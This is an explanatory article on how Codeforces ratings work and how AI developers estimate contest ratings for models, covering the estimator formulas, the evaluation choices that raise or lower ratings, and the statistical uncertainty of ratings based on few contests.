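# What top programming-contest ratings can show about superhuman coding ability

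## What does a Codeforces rating measure?

In competitive programming, contestants all get the same puzzles at the same moment and write short programs to solve them against the clock. A server tests each program, which counts only if it produces the right output for every test input within limits on running time and memory. The website Codeforces hosts some of the best-known regular contests. Each competitor there has a rating, a number that estimates skill. The site's founder, the programmer Mike Mirzayanov, designed the scale so that the difference between two people's ratings predicts which of them will finish higher.

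AI developers use Codeforces ratings to measure how well their models code. Tens of thousands of active people already have ratings, so a single number shows where a model ranks among them. In 2026 developers reported ratings that fewer than ten people could match, and talk of "superhuman" coding followed. How well these ratings support that description depends on what they measure, which in turn depends on what people do in a contest.

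### Inside a round

Under Mirzayanov's default rules, a round lasts two hours and has five problems, though organisers often change both. Contestants can read all the problems from the start. A typical problem describes a situation (a row of numbers, a network of roads), says how large the input can be, and asks for a program that computes some answer. The hard part is usually finding a fast enough algorithm rather than typing the program. If the input can contain 200,000 numbers, for example, the obvious method of comparing every pair takes about 20 billion steps, which is too slow to finish within the time limit.

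The contestant submits a complete program as a single file. The server immediately runs it on a small set of hidden tests, called pretests, and reports either that it passed or the number of the first test it failed. A program that passes earns only provisional points. After the round, the server runs the remaining programs on the full set of tests, and any that fail earn nothing. During the round, a contestant who gives up the right to resubmit a problem may also read solutions to it by others in the same "room" of about 40 contestants and propose an input that will make one fail. A successful "hack" earns 100 points, and an unsuccessful one loses 50.

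Speed and accuracy both feed into the score. djm03178, a Codeforces user who wrote a guide to the scoring in 2024, gives the formula. Take a problem with initial value x, and a contestant who solves it in minute t of a contest lasting d minutes, after w failed attempts. The contestant earns

max( 0.3x, x − ⌊120·x·t / (250·d)⌋ − 50w )

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. In a two-hour round, a 1000-point problem loses 4 points a minute. Solving it after half an hour with one failed attempt earns 1000 − 120 − 50 = 830. Solving the same problem cleanly in the very last minute earns about 520, barely more than a 500-point problem earns at the start. No correct solution earns less than 30% of the initial value, however late or clumsy it was.

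Codeforces sorts its contests into divisions by rating so that beginners don't face problems meant for champions. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang et al., 2025), a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists the limits for contests held between May and November 2024. Division 1 was for people rated 1900 and up, Division 2 for those up to 2100, Division 3 up to 1600 and Division 4 up to 1400. Combined "Div. 1 + 2" rounds were open to all. Divisions 3 and 4 also use simpler scoring, which ranks contestants by the number of problems they solve and breaks ties by lower total penalty. The penalty for each solved problem is the minute of the successful submission plus ten for each failed one before it.

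Points affect a contestant's Codeforces rating only by determining the order of finish. Winning by 3000 points changes the rating by the same amount as winning by one point against the same opponents. The rating therefore reflects how many problems someone can solve, and how hard those problems are, only through who finishes above and below them.

### The win formula

Codeforces adapted its ratings from the Elo system, which chess uses. If contestant i has rating r_i and contestant j has rating r_j, the probability that i finishes above j is

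P = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

If the two ratings are equal, the exponent is zero, so P = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If i is rated 200 points higher, the exponent is −0.5, and P = 1/(1 + 0.316) = 0.76. If i is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is −1, and P = 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91. Mirzayanov rounds the last two to 0.75 and 0.9.

Under the rating formula, every 400 points of difference multiplies the higher-rated contestant's odds of finishing ahead by ten, so a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one and an 800-point gap means a hundred to one. The odds depend only on the gap, so they are the same for 1400 against 1000 as for 3800 against 3400.

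The rating formula makes a strong assumption about how skill works. It implies that if A beats B ten times for every loss, and B does the same to C, then A must beat C a hundred times for every loss. Real contestants may not fit this pattern. Someone who is fast on easy problems but very weak at geometry might beat some opponents much more often than the two ratings suggest. The formula seems to be a decent summary where thousands of people with similar ratings keep competing, and new results constantly correct their ratings. Where few people have similar ratings, there is much less data to support the formula or correct the ratings.

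### How a contest changes a rating

Codeforces kept its exact rule for updating ratings private until October 2015, when Mike Mirzayanov published it in *Open Codeforces Rating System* (2015). The rule compares the place a person finished in with the place expected from the contestants' ratings.

It begins with the expected place, which Codeforces calls the seed. For each contestant, take every other contestant's probability of finishing above them, add these up, and add one:

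expected place of i = 1 + Σ P(j finishes above i), summing over all other contestants j

The "plus one" is there because a contestant whom nobody beats comes 1st, not 0th. Mirzayanov's example is Gennady Korotkevich of Belarus, who competes under the handle tourist. He had a rating of 3503 before the Division 1 contest of Codeforces Round 318, and his expected place was about 1.7. In the same contest, Petr had a rating of 3029 and an expected place of about 10.7.

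An expected place of 1.7 means that the other contestants' chances of beating tourist added up to about 0.7. By the win formula, Petr's chance was only 6%. The rest came from everybody else, each with a small chance of beating him. With so many opponents, even someone far ahead of the rest shouldn't expect to win every time.

Codeforces can't work out contestants' expected places just by sorting them by rating, because those places also depend on the gaps between ratings. A comment under Mirzayanov's first post on ratings, from around 2010, gives an extreme example. A contestant rated 3000 should expect to come first among people rated 1000, but somewhere in the middle among people rated 2999.

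Next the rule takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places (the square root of their product). Mirzayanov describes it as something like an average, shifted towards the better place. Someone expected to come 100th who came 400th gets √(100 × 400) = 200, where an ordinary average would give 250. Geometric means work on ratios, so falling from 10th to 20th counts as the same proportional drop as falling from 100th to 200th.

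Codeforces then finds the rating R at which the contestant's expected place would have equalled that mean, and moves the contestant's rating halfway to R. It also adjusts everyone's rating slightly to keep the scale from inflating.

Running tourist through this shows how it behaves at the top. The numbers are approximate, because they start from the rounded 1.7.

- If he wins, the geometric mean is √(1.7 × 1) = 1.30. For an expected place of 1.30, the others' chances must add up to 0.30 instead of 0.70. Small chances shrink tenfold for every 400 points, so R comes out about 145 points higher, near 3650. He gains about 70.
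- If he comes second, the mean is √(1.7 × 2) = 1.84, R is about 30 points lower, and he loses around 15.
- If he comes fifth, the mean is 2.92, R is roughly 175 points lower, and he loses nearly 90.

Because tourist's expected place is 1.7 and actual places are whole numbers, his rating changes after every contest, even when he performs exactly as well as it implies. Finishing fifth out of hundreds lowers his rating by more than a win raises it.

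Codeforces tests each rating update for two properties that Mirzayanov says the results must satisfy. If contestant A was rated below contestant B before the contest and also finished below B, A's new rating can't be higher than B's. If A finished above B instead, A must gain at least as much rating as B. These basic sanity checks don't measure how accurate the ratings are.

Each contest moves a rating only part of the way toward the performance rating, which is the rating that contest alone would imply. A person's rating therefore works as a running average of perhaps dozens of contests, with the recent ones counting most, and it varies far less than the performance rating.

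### Problems have ratings too

Codeforces also rates each problem on the same scale as contestants. When Codeforces introduced problem ratings, Mirzayanov explained them with the win formula, treating the problem as an opponent. A contestant whose rating equals the problem's has about an even chance of solving it in a typical round. The chance is 0.75 if the problem is rated 200 points lower than the contestant, and 0.9 if it is rated 400 points lower. In *CODEELO*, Division 1 problems had an average rating of 2533, compared with 1779 in Division 2 and 1276 in Division 4.

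A problem's rating reflects time pressure as well as depth, because a contestant in a typical round has two hours and several other problems to solve. Given a free weekend, many people would solve problems several hundred points above their own rating.

A problem's rating depends only on solutions submitted during the contest, so ratings become less reliable as problems get harder. Users noticed this almost at once. One asked why a problem that 40 people had solved in the contest was rated 2900, when another that 20 had solved in the same contest was rated 2700. Another pointed to a problem rated 2700 that nobody had solved in the contest. Others complained that the order of problems affects their ratings, because a contestant who gets stuck on a long fourth problem may never look at an easy fifth one, which then appears hard. These effects matter little around 1500, where thousands of attempts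 average them out, but near the top of the scale a problem's rating can depend on what a dozen people happened to try during the contest.

### Titles and percentiles

Every rating comes with a title and a colour. A competitor rated below 1200 is a "newbie" with a grey name. The titles go up through pupil, specialist and expert to candidate master at 1900, master at 2100 and grandmaster at 2400. The highest title, legendary grandmaster, starts at 3000.

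The best data on how ratings are distributed comes from the user 123gjweq2, who collected the ratings of 89,352 active competitors in March 2024. These competitors had entered at least one contest in the previous six months and at least six in total, since a newcomer's rating takes several contests to settle. The median was 1143, so more than half were grey, and the standard deviation was 378. A rating of 1900 was at the 94th percentile, 2400 at the 99.2nd, and 3000 at the 99.93rd, which means only about 60 of the competitors were legendary grandmasters.

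In May 2026, Benq had the highest human rating on Codeforces at 3792, followed by VivaciousAubergine at 3647 and jiangly at 3631. Further down, tourist was eighth at 3428 and Um_nik was tenth at 3376. The top one percent of competitors therefore spanned roughly 1400 points, from just under 2400 to 3792, compared with about 1250 points between the median competitor and the 99th percentile.

A percentile shows what share of competitors someone has passed, but very little about how far ahead the rest are. A competitor rated 3000 is already in the top tenth of a percent, yet the win formula gives Benq about a 99% chance of finishing above that person. Benq's chance against the tenth-ranked person in the world is still about 92%.

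Codeforces percentiles compare people who regularly enter programming contests for fun. Many excellent software engineers have never entered one, so the median competitor on Codeforces isn't the median programmer.

### Ratings that developers report for AI systems

Unlike human competitors' ratings, an AI system's rating is usually estimated by its developer, who runs the model on past contests, inserts its score into the human standings and works out the rating that the resulting place implies. The table shows the date each developer announced its system.

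| System | Developer | Announced | Reported rating | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | DeepMind | February 2022 | roughly 1200–1300 | history |
| o1 | OpenAI | September 2024 | 1673 | history |
| o3 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 2724 | history |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Google | February 2026 | 3455 | recent |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 3206 (later 3348) | recent |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | September 2026 | 3471 | recent |

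The Codeforces ratings that AI companies report for their models have risen quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI put GPT-4o at 808, the 11th percentile of human competitors, and a version of o1 trained further for programming contests at 1807, according to a passage that the user sberens quoted on Codeforces. Seventeen months later, the user dhuamanilu relayed Google's figure of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Google says the model reached that rating without tools, meaning that it couldn't run its code before submitting.

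The newest figure in the table comes from DeepSeek's model card, which the hosting company DeepInfra reproduces. The card lists V4.1-Flash at 3471 with reasoning effort set to maximum. That would have put it seventh on the human list of May 2026, between strapple at 3515 and Radewoosh at 3461. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), makes a more modest claim: that the model's reasoning, including in competitive programming, is comparable to that of the top open-source models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

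DeepSeek has published two different ratings under the name DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The April model card lists 3206, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) equates the model's result with 23rd place among human competitors. The September card lists 3348 and doesn't explain the change. By the win formula, a contestant rated 3348 beats one rated 3206 about 69% of the time. The difference is nearly as large as the one between Benq and the second-ranked human. DeepSeek may have changed the contests, the settings or the model itself. Whatever the cause, the discrepancy is a good reason not to read much into a gap of a hundred points between two AI systems.

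The table also doesn't rank today's best models, because the September card gives no Codeforces rating for Anthropic's Opus 5.0 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A missing rating isn't evidence of how good or bad a model is.

### Three things "superhuman" can mean

People use "superhuman" for at least three different claims. Each can be stated as a probability of finishing above someone, which is helpful because such a statement can turn out to be false.

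The weakest claim is that a system is better than nearly all humans, meaning that for at least 99.9% of active competitors, it has a better than even chance of finishing above that person in a contest they both enter. On the 2024 distribution, a true rating of 3000 is enough. Every 2026 entry in the table meets this threshold if its rating is right. Contest results would refute the claim if competitors well outside the top 0.1% kept finishing ahead of the system more than half the time.

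A stronger claim is that the system has a better than even chance of finishing above the strongest human competitor. This requires a higher rating than the top person's, which in May 2026 meant more than 3792. No system in the table is rated that high. If the ratings are taken at face value, a system at 3471 would finish above Benq about 14% of the time.

Testing this claim requires naming the human before the contest starts. The winner of a round with several hundred people was probably both very good and a bit lucky, so beating whoever wins is a harder test than beating the best contestant. Suppose the system finished behind the person named in advance in nine or more of ten contests. If its chance of finishing ahead were better than even each time, a run that bad would happen at most about 1% of the time.

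By "superhuman", most readers probably mean something stronger still, that a system beats the best human almost every time, as a modern chess engine does. A 95% chance of winning is a reasonable threshold for "almost every time". By the win formula, that requires a lead of about 510 points, or a rating of roughly 4300 against Benq in May 2026. A 99% chance requires a lead of about 800 points and a rating of almost 4600. Far fewer defeats are enough to reject this claim. A system that really beat the best human 95% of the time would lose three or more contests out of ten only about once in ninety such series.

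## How is a rating calculated for an AI system?

Codeforces restricts the use of AI during rounds, so developers usually rate a model using simulated contests, in which it attempts the problems of a past contest, rather than through a Codeforces account. A formula called an estimator then converts the results into a rating. Developers and researchers use three main estimators, which can give ratings a couple of hundred points apart for the same results.

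### Inserting the system into the standings

The most direct estimator, rank insertion, runs Codeforces' expected-place formula backwards. It starts from the system's place and looks for the rating that would have predicted it. If the system would have come in place m among n humans with ratings r_1 to r_n, its performance rating is the value of r that solves

m = 1 + Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400)), summing over all n humans

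Each term in the sum is the chance that one particular human finishes above the system. Raising r makes every term smaller, so only one value of r can fit. A computer finds it by trial and error.

Suppose 1,000 people entered a contest, and a system's score would have put it behind 300 of them. The table shows the win formula's prediction of how many people would finish ahead of the system, for three guesses at its rating.

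| Humans' rating | Number of people | Expected ahead if system is 1600 | Expected ahead if system is 1640 | Expected ahead if system is 1700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 100 | 91 | 89 | 85 |
| 1700 | 200 | 128 | 117 | 100 |
| 1400 | 400 | 96 | 80 | 60 |
| 1100 | 300 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 331 | 299 | 254 |

A rating of 1600 is too low because it predicts that 331 people would finish ahead of the system, and 1700 is too high. A rating of 1640 predicts 299, so the system's performance rating is just under 1640. If the system had solved one more problem and finished behind only 150 people, the same calculation would have given about 1870.

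Quan and colleagues use this method in *CODEELO*, although their printed formula leaves out the "plus one". The omission changes the rating by only about one point in the example above, but it matters near the top of the standings, where a single place changes the rating far more.

*CODEELO* covers 387 problems from 54 contests. Quan and colleagues calculate a separate performance rating for each contest and average them, whereas Codeforces updates a person's rating after each contest. Averaging gives every contest equal weight and tends to cancel out luck.

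The average still depends on which contests it includes. OpenAI's o1-mini, the strongest of the 33 models tested, was rated 1578 overall, but 1197 in the combined Div. 1 + 2 rounds, 1541 in Division 2 and 1906 in Division 3. If the win formula described the model perfectly, these ratings would be roughly equal. The 700-point spread suggests that the model is much better at some kinds of contest than humans with the same overall rating.

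Later papers have built on this method. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) draws on it to rate small open models from Nvidia. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rate a system in which four AI agents cooperate to plan, write, test and try to break each solution.

### Fitting one rating to all the contests

OpenAI rated o3 differently. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the method, called maximum likelihood, which finds the single rating that makes the system's results across all contests most probable.

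The method treats a contest as a set of duels between the system and each human. Let p_j be the chance, by the win formula, that a system rated R beats a human rated r_j. OpenAI describes the rest in words. Written as a formula, the estimate is the R that maximises

Σ over contests of (1/n) × [ Σ ln p_j over the humans it beat + Σ ln(1 − p_j) over the humans who beat it ]

where n is the number of humans in that contest. Dividing by n is the natural reading of OpenAI's remark that it averages so that crowded contests don't count for more. (OpenAI's printed win formula also lacks its "1 +", which must be a misprint, since without it some probabilities would be greater than one.)

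For a single contest, calculus shows that the sum is largest when the number of people the system beat equals the number it was expected to beat. Rank insertion uses the same condition, so the two methods give the same rating for any single contest.

Rank insertion and maximum likelihood can give different ratings over several contests. Suppose a system enters two, each against 100 people rated exactly 2000, and beats 50 of them in one and 99 in the other. Rank insertion gives 2000 for the first contest and 2798 for the second, for an average of 2399. Maximum likelihood gives 2186, the single rating at which the system would beat 74.5% of its opponents on average. Averaging performance ratings gives a lot of weight to very strong results, because each extra place near the top adds so many points. An outright win is the extreme case, since it has no finite rating in a single contest.

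### Rating a system by the problems it solves

The last estimator ignores the other contestants and treats each problem as an opponent whose strength is its problem rating. The win formula then gives π_i, the probability that a system rated r solves a problem rated d_i. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for its benchmark of problems from Codeforces and international student contests.

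Let y_i be 1 if the system solved problem i and 0 if it didn't. The estimate is the r that maximises

Σ [ y_i ln π_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − π_i) ] − (r − μ)² / (2σ²)

The sum measures how well a rating fits the successes and failures. The final term is a prior, which represents the assumption, made before any results come in, that the rating is probably near μ, give or take σ.

*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimator for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a prior of μ = 3100 and σ = 500. The 3100 is loosely based on the model's published rating, but this apparent circularity has little effect on the result. At the paper's highest estimate, 3256, the prior has about the same effect as removing a tenth of one solved problem out of 73. The prior becomes important only when a system solves every problem, because without it the estimated rating would rise without limit.

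This estimator is useful because it corrects for problem difficulty. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model set to reason for longer, solved 75% of problems about "two pointers", a simple way of scanning a list, but only 37% of those about segment trees, a more advanced way of storing data. The segment-tree problems were harder, though, with an average rating of 2629, against 1777 for the two-pointer problems. After the correction, the model's rating was 1923 on two pointers and 2495 on segment trees.

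The drawback is that any error in a problem's rating carries over to the system's rating. Two problems in OpenAI's o3 evaluation show how large such errors can be. They were the last problems in their contests, where organisers usually put the hardest one, and o3 solved neither in over a thousand tries. Yet their official ratings are 1900 and 2000. A system rated 2700 should solve problems with those ratings about 99% of the time, so each miss would count heavily against it in the estimate.

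Zheng and colleagues call their estimator speed-neutral because it gives no points for quick solutions. That is only partly true, since the problem ratings reflect the time pressure on human contestants, which the models weren't under.

### How OpenAI rated o3

o3 is an old model by now, but OpenAI described its evaluation in enough detail to follow each step.

The test set was 12 contests held between 23 December 2023 and 30 August 2024. OpenAI calls them Division 1 contests, though eight were also open to Division 2 competitors. All 12 took place after o3's training data cutoff. OpenAI left out one other contest because it included an interactive problem, in which the contestant's program exchanges messages with the judge's program, and that problem was inconvenient to grade.

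For each problem, o3 produced 1,162 programs. It could run code while it worked, and it often wrote a slow but simple solution to check the output of a faster one. A learned scoring function then ranked the programs, and OpenAI submitted up to ten of them. A problem counted as solved if any of them passed. The ten-attempt limit came from DeepMind's work on AlphaCode.

OpenAI ran its own copy of the full tests for each problem. It also submitted its solutions for the hardest problems to Codeforces to check that this copy behaved like the real judge.

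Codeforces gives more points for quick solutions, so o3's score had to account for solving time. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the humans who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. Its total score determined its place in each contest, and the maximum-likelihood estimator turned the 12 places into a rating. OpenAI checked that the method recovered the known ratings of human contestants.

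o3's calculated rating was 2724, in the 99.8th percentile, which would put it among the top 200 active competitors. But the strongest people who had entered at least eight of the 12 contests solved more than 85% of the problems, while o3 solved 73 of 102, or 72%, according to a tally of OpenAI's problem-by-problem table.

The table also shows how much the ranking step contributed. o3 solved 62 of its 73 problems with the first program it submitted, and only one took more than three failed attempts. For 11 of the 73, ten programs picked at random would probably all have failed, and ten random picks for each would have solved fewer than two of the 11 on average. On one of these problems, rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, and the first submission was one of the six.

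o3's results were also less regular than a human's. It solved problems rated 3300 and 3400, where the win formula gives a 2724-rated contestant a 2% to 4% chance. It failed one rated 2000 that was only the second problem in its contest, where the formula gives about 98%.

### Which choices raise or lower the rating

Every evaluation has to settle matters that an ordinary contest settles by itself. The table compares four of them.

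| Evaluation | Submissions per problem | Assumed solving time | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CODEELO* | Up to 8 | First minute | Codeforces itself |
| o3 | Up to 10, chosen from 1,162 programs | Median human solver | OpenAI's copy of the full tests |
| *LiveCodeBench Pro*, main ranking | 1 | Ignored | The contests' full tests |
| *OpenDeepThink* | 1, after about 285 calls to the model | Ignored | Local copy that agrees with Codeforces 99% of the time |

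Allowing more attempts per problem can raise a rating by hundreds of points. Zheng and colleagues rated o4-mini, at medium reasoning effort, at 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. By the win formula, the ten-attempt version would beat the one-attempt version about 96% of the time.

Human contestants can resubmit for a penalty, and problem ratings reflect their success after all those attempts. Limiting a model to one attempt therefore puts it at a disadvantage. Ten attempts without a penalty favour the model, because a person who guessed that freely would lose points. *CODEELO* and the o3 evaluation both penalize failed attempts, which is closer to the real rules. Quan and colleagues think their limit of eight attempts may make ratings slightly too low.

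o3 also got to try again after failing the full tests, whereas human contestants see only their pretest results until the round is over. OpenAI argues that this made little difference, because the pretests in Division 1 are usually thorough and o3 rarely needed many attempts.

**Choosing what to submit.** A limit on submissions matters much less if the system can write hundreds of programs and pick the best. OpenAI measured the effect of this selection on o1-ioi, a version of o1 it trained for programming contests. Throwing out programs that failed the public examples raised the model's rating from 1807 to 2092, and a fuller selection procedure raised it to 2214.

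In *OpenDeepThink*, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 20 solutions, compares them in pairs, rewrites the better ones using the resulting criticisms, and repeats this three times before submitting a single program. That program was correct on 96% of 73 recent Codeforces problems, the same share for which at least one of the 20 original solutions was correct. The procedure therefore did as well with one submission as submitting all 20 original solutions would have.

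Selection hasn't always been this effective. When o1-ioi attempted the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, it scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal.

**Solving time.** Quan and colleagues assume that the model submits all its solutions in the first minute. Under the standard scoring rule, a 2000-point problem is worth 1992 points at that point, but only 1280 after an hour and a half. A system that loses almost no points for time will finish above nearly everyone who solves the same problems. Zheng and colleagues estimate that this assumption adds 200 to 300 points to a rating.

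OpenAI's use of the median human score removes most of that advantage. OpenAI says o3 would have had a higher rating with its real thinking times, given enough computers to work on everything at once.

A person can work on only one problem at a time, but an AI system can run many calls at once. A call to Gemini 3.1 Pro takes about 200 seconds on these problems, so the 285 calls *OpenDeepThink* makes for a single problem would take almost 16 hours one after another. In parallel, they take about 27 minutes. Zhou and colleagues' estimator ignores time, so neither figure affects the rating. By contrast, Li and colleagues require each contest to finish in one session within the official time limit.

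**Tests.** Codeforces doesn't publish all of its tests in a form that is easy to collect, so some benchmarks rely on tests their creators wrote or generated. Weak tests favour the system by accepting wrong programs. Quan and colleagues cite figures showing that, of the programs that pass all the tests in CodeContests, an earlier dataset from the AlphaCode project, about 4% still give a wrong answer on Codeforces and about 42% run too slowly.

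Missing judges can instead make a system's rating too low. In a random sample of 100 problems, Quan and colleagues found 30 that have more than one correct output. A benchmark that compares each answer with a single stored one would reject correct solutions to these problems. Quan and colleagues avoid both errors by having a bot submit the programs to Codeforces.

If a problem and its solution were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answer from memory, which inflates its rating. OpenAI used contests held after o3's training cutoff and searched for similar text in case something had leaked. Zheng and colleagues collected problems while the contests were still running, before anyone had posted solutions.

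The ratings in *Solvita* are much less reliable. Li and colleagues report that their system reached 3000 or more with each of three underlying models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the models alone reached 2700 to 2850. They used Codeforces rounds 952 to 963, which they describe as later than the models' training data. But OpenAI's contest list dates Round 942 to April 2024 and Round 969 to August 2024, so these rounds took place between those dates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an early 2025 model, already had a training cutoff of January 2025. Models from 2026 have almost certainly had the chance to see these problems and their published solutions.

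Human contestants run their programs on the examples in the problem statement before submitting. Models in *LiveCodeBench Pro* couldn't, which put them at a disadvantage. Zheng and colleagues compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by humans of similar rating, and 45 more of o3-mini's than of the humans' failed even those examples.

Leaving out interactive problems probably raises a model's rating. o4-mini-high's rating on them was around 1500, against 2116 overall. OpenAI left out only one contest because of such problems, so the effect on o3's rating was probably small.

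Even the choice of programming language affects the rating. When free to choose a language, nearly all the models in *CODEELO* wrote Python more than 95% of the time, but every model that Quan and colleagues tested in both languages had a higher rating in C++, which runs faster.

### What LiveCodeBench Pro found in 2025

Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark to examine claims that AI had overtaken elite human programmers. It had 584 problems by April 2025, and medallists from international programming contests labelled the skills each one required. In the main ranking, every model had one attempt and no tools.

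The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy problems (rated up to 2000) and 53% of the medium ones (2000 to 3000). No model solved any of the hard ones, rated above 3000. o4-mini-high's overall rating of 2116 put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. Zheng and colleagues concluded that models still fell significantly short of the best people, especially on problems that depend on a new insight rather than a known technique. Compared with the human failures, o3-mini's failures included 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in writing the code.

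OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini, about 600 points higher. Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the difference to multiple attempts and conjecture that tools account for most of the rest. Their evidence about tools is weak. The ten-attempt rating of 2334 was for medium reasoning effort, because running the high setting ten times cost too much, and OpenAI's rating came from different problems and probably a different estimator.

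The zero on hard problems is also partly due to the test conditions. In OpenAI's evaluation, o3 solved three of the 22 problems rated above 3000, with ten submissions chosen from 1,162 programs. A single program would have solved those three problems between 3% and 12% of the time. Even so, three out of 22 is far below the best humans, and both OpenAI and Zheng and colleagues said the very top people were still ahead.

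*OpenDeepThink*, which shares several authors with *LiveCodeBench Pro*, uses the same estimator on 73 problems rated from about 2000 to 3100, all from rounds held after August 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80% of them with one attempt and no tools, which gave it a rating of 2851. That rating is over 700 points higher than the best model's a year earlier under similar conditions, though on different problems. With the full selection procedure, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 3256, with a 95% confidence interval from 3049 to 3655.

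The conclusion that AI falls well short of strong grandmasters is therefore out of date. The 3256 estimate is still below the 3376 rating of the tenth-ranked human in May 2026, and it depends heavily on which three of the 73 problems the system missed. The problem set also contains almost nothing from the hard tier on which every model scored zero in 2025. If the ratings of about 3460 that Google and DeepSeek reported in 2026 are right, their systems should solve a problem rated 3100 nearly 90% of the time.

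## How uncertain is a rating based on a few contests?

A Codeforces round can have 15,000 entrants, so a system's rating from a single round seems to rest on 15,000 comparisons with people. If those comparisons were independent, like separate games of chess, one round would fix the rating almost exactly. The win formula would put its standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) at

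400 / ( ln 10 × √Σ p_j(1 − p_j) ), summing over all opponents

where p_j is the system's chance of finishing above opponent j. In the earlier example with 1,000 contestants, the sum is about 135, so the performance rating of 1640 would have a standard error of 15 points. But one more solved problem would have raised that rating to about 1870, so 15 points can't be right.

### One contest is one performance

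The formula fails because all 1,000 comparisons use the same score, which the system gets from one set of programs. If the system misses a problem it would normally solve, it drops behind hundreds of people at once, and adding more contestants wouldn't reduce that error.

*An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021) describes a rating system called Elo-MMR. It gives each contestant a skill, which changes slowly, and a separate performance in each contest, which is the skill plus some luck. The standings rank these performances. Ebtekar and Liu show that with thousands of opponents, the standings determine a contestant's performance so precisely that the system can treat it as known. The luck in that performance stays the same size however many people enter, so the number of contests matters far more than the number of opponents for estimating skill.

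The win formula implies how large that luck should be. It treats the gap between two people's performances as random, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 315 points. If both people contribute equally, each one's performance has a standard deviation of 315/√2, or about 223 points. So even if the formula described a contestant perfectly, their performance rating would often be 200 points above or below their true rating.

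### Variation between contests and between runs

An AI system's performance rating varies for two reasons. Contests differ, and one round may suit the system while the next depends on a kind of geometry it can't do. A language model also picks its words partly at random, so two attempts at the same round can produce different programs. Nobody can measure this run-to-run variation in people, who would remember the problems on a second attempt, but a developer can run a model on the same problems as often as the budget allows.

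Suppose a system attempts K contests and repeats each one R times. If B is the standard deviation between contests and W is the standard deviation between runs of the same contest, the standard error of the average rating is

√( (B² + W²/R) / K )

Repeating the runs shrinks only the W² term. Adding contests shrinks both.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough estimate of B and W. It reports ratings for a small open model from Nvidia on 40 contests, once without tools and once able to run Python code. In Round 1015, the model without Python solved seven problems and would have come 4th of 11,206, for a performance rating of 3830. With Python it solved six of the same seven and would have come 55th, for a rating of 3008. Python is very unlikely to have made the model 800 points worse, so most of the difference is probably luck on one problem.

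Eleven of the 40 contests were Division 1 rounds or rounds open to everyone. Treating the two versions as two runs, B comes out at roughly 430 points and W at roughly 275 on those 11 contests. Any real effect of Python counts towards W here, so the true run-to-run variation may be a little smaller. With these values, the standard error of an average rating would be:

| Runs per contest | 12 contests | 48 contests |
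|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 74 |
| 10 | 128 | 64 |
| Unlimited | 125 | 63 |

Running 12 contests ten times each instead of once lowers the standard error from 148 to 128 and takes 120 runs. Running 48 contests once each lowers it to 74 and takes 48 runs.

Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models on the same contests, because a hard round lowers both ratings and much of the effect cancels. In the Nvidia data, the version with Python averaged 60 points higher on the 11 contests. Using the same contests for both versions reduces the standard error of that difference from about 220 points to about 120, which is still far too large to show that Python helped.

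### How wide the interval is

Quan and colleagues measured how much ratings vary across the 54 contests in *CODEELO*. For most of the models they examined, the standard deviation was between 300 and 500 points. They attribute this to the models' limited ability, since a model that solves one or two problems per contest gets a much higher rating for a contest if it solves another.

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of contests. For 54 contests, that gives 41 to 68 points, consistent with the roughly 50 that Quan and colleagues report. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, and intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. With a standard error of around 50, a *CODEELO* rating is therefore uncertain by roughly 100 points in each direction.

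With only 12 contests, the number OpenAI used for o3, the same spread gives a standard error of 87 to 144 points and an interval of 170 to 283 points either side. If o3's results varied that much, the interval around its rating of 2724 would be about 2550 to 2890 at best and 2440 to 3010 at worst. These figures are only a guide, because OpenAI's maximum-likelihood method gives extreme results less weight than averaging does. But when the spread is estimated from only 12 results, the standard error should be multiplied by about 2.2, which widens the interval to between 190 and 320 points either side.

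Halving the width of a rating's uncertainty interval takes four times as many contests, and developers can't always find that many. For a new model, few contests have taken place since its training data ends.

If weak models vary so much because they solve so few problems, stronger models should vary less. The Nvidia papers list a rating for every contest, so we can check this. The older models come from Wang and colleagues, and all three models had up to eight attempts per problem.

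| Model | Contests | Average rating | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 51, all divisions | 1789 | 387 | 54 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-14B | 51, all divisions | about 1930 | about 355 | about 50 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, no tools | 40, Divisions 1 and 2 | 2320 | 411 | 65 |
| The same model, Division 1 and open rounds only | 11 | 2761 | 578 | 174 |
| The same model, Division 2 rounds only | 29 | 2152 | 100 | 19 |

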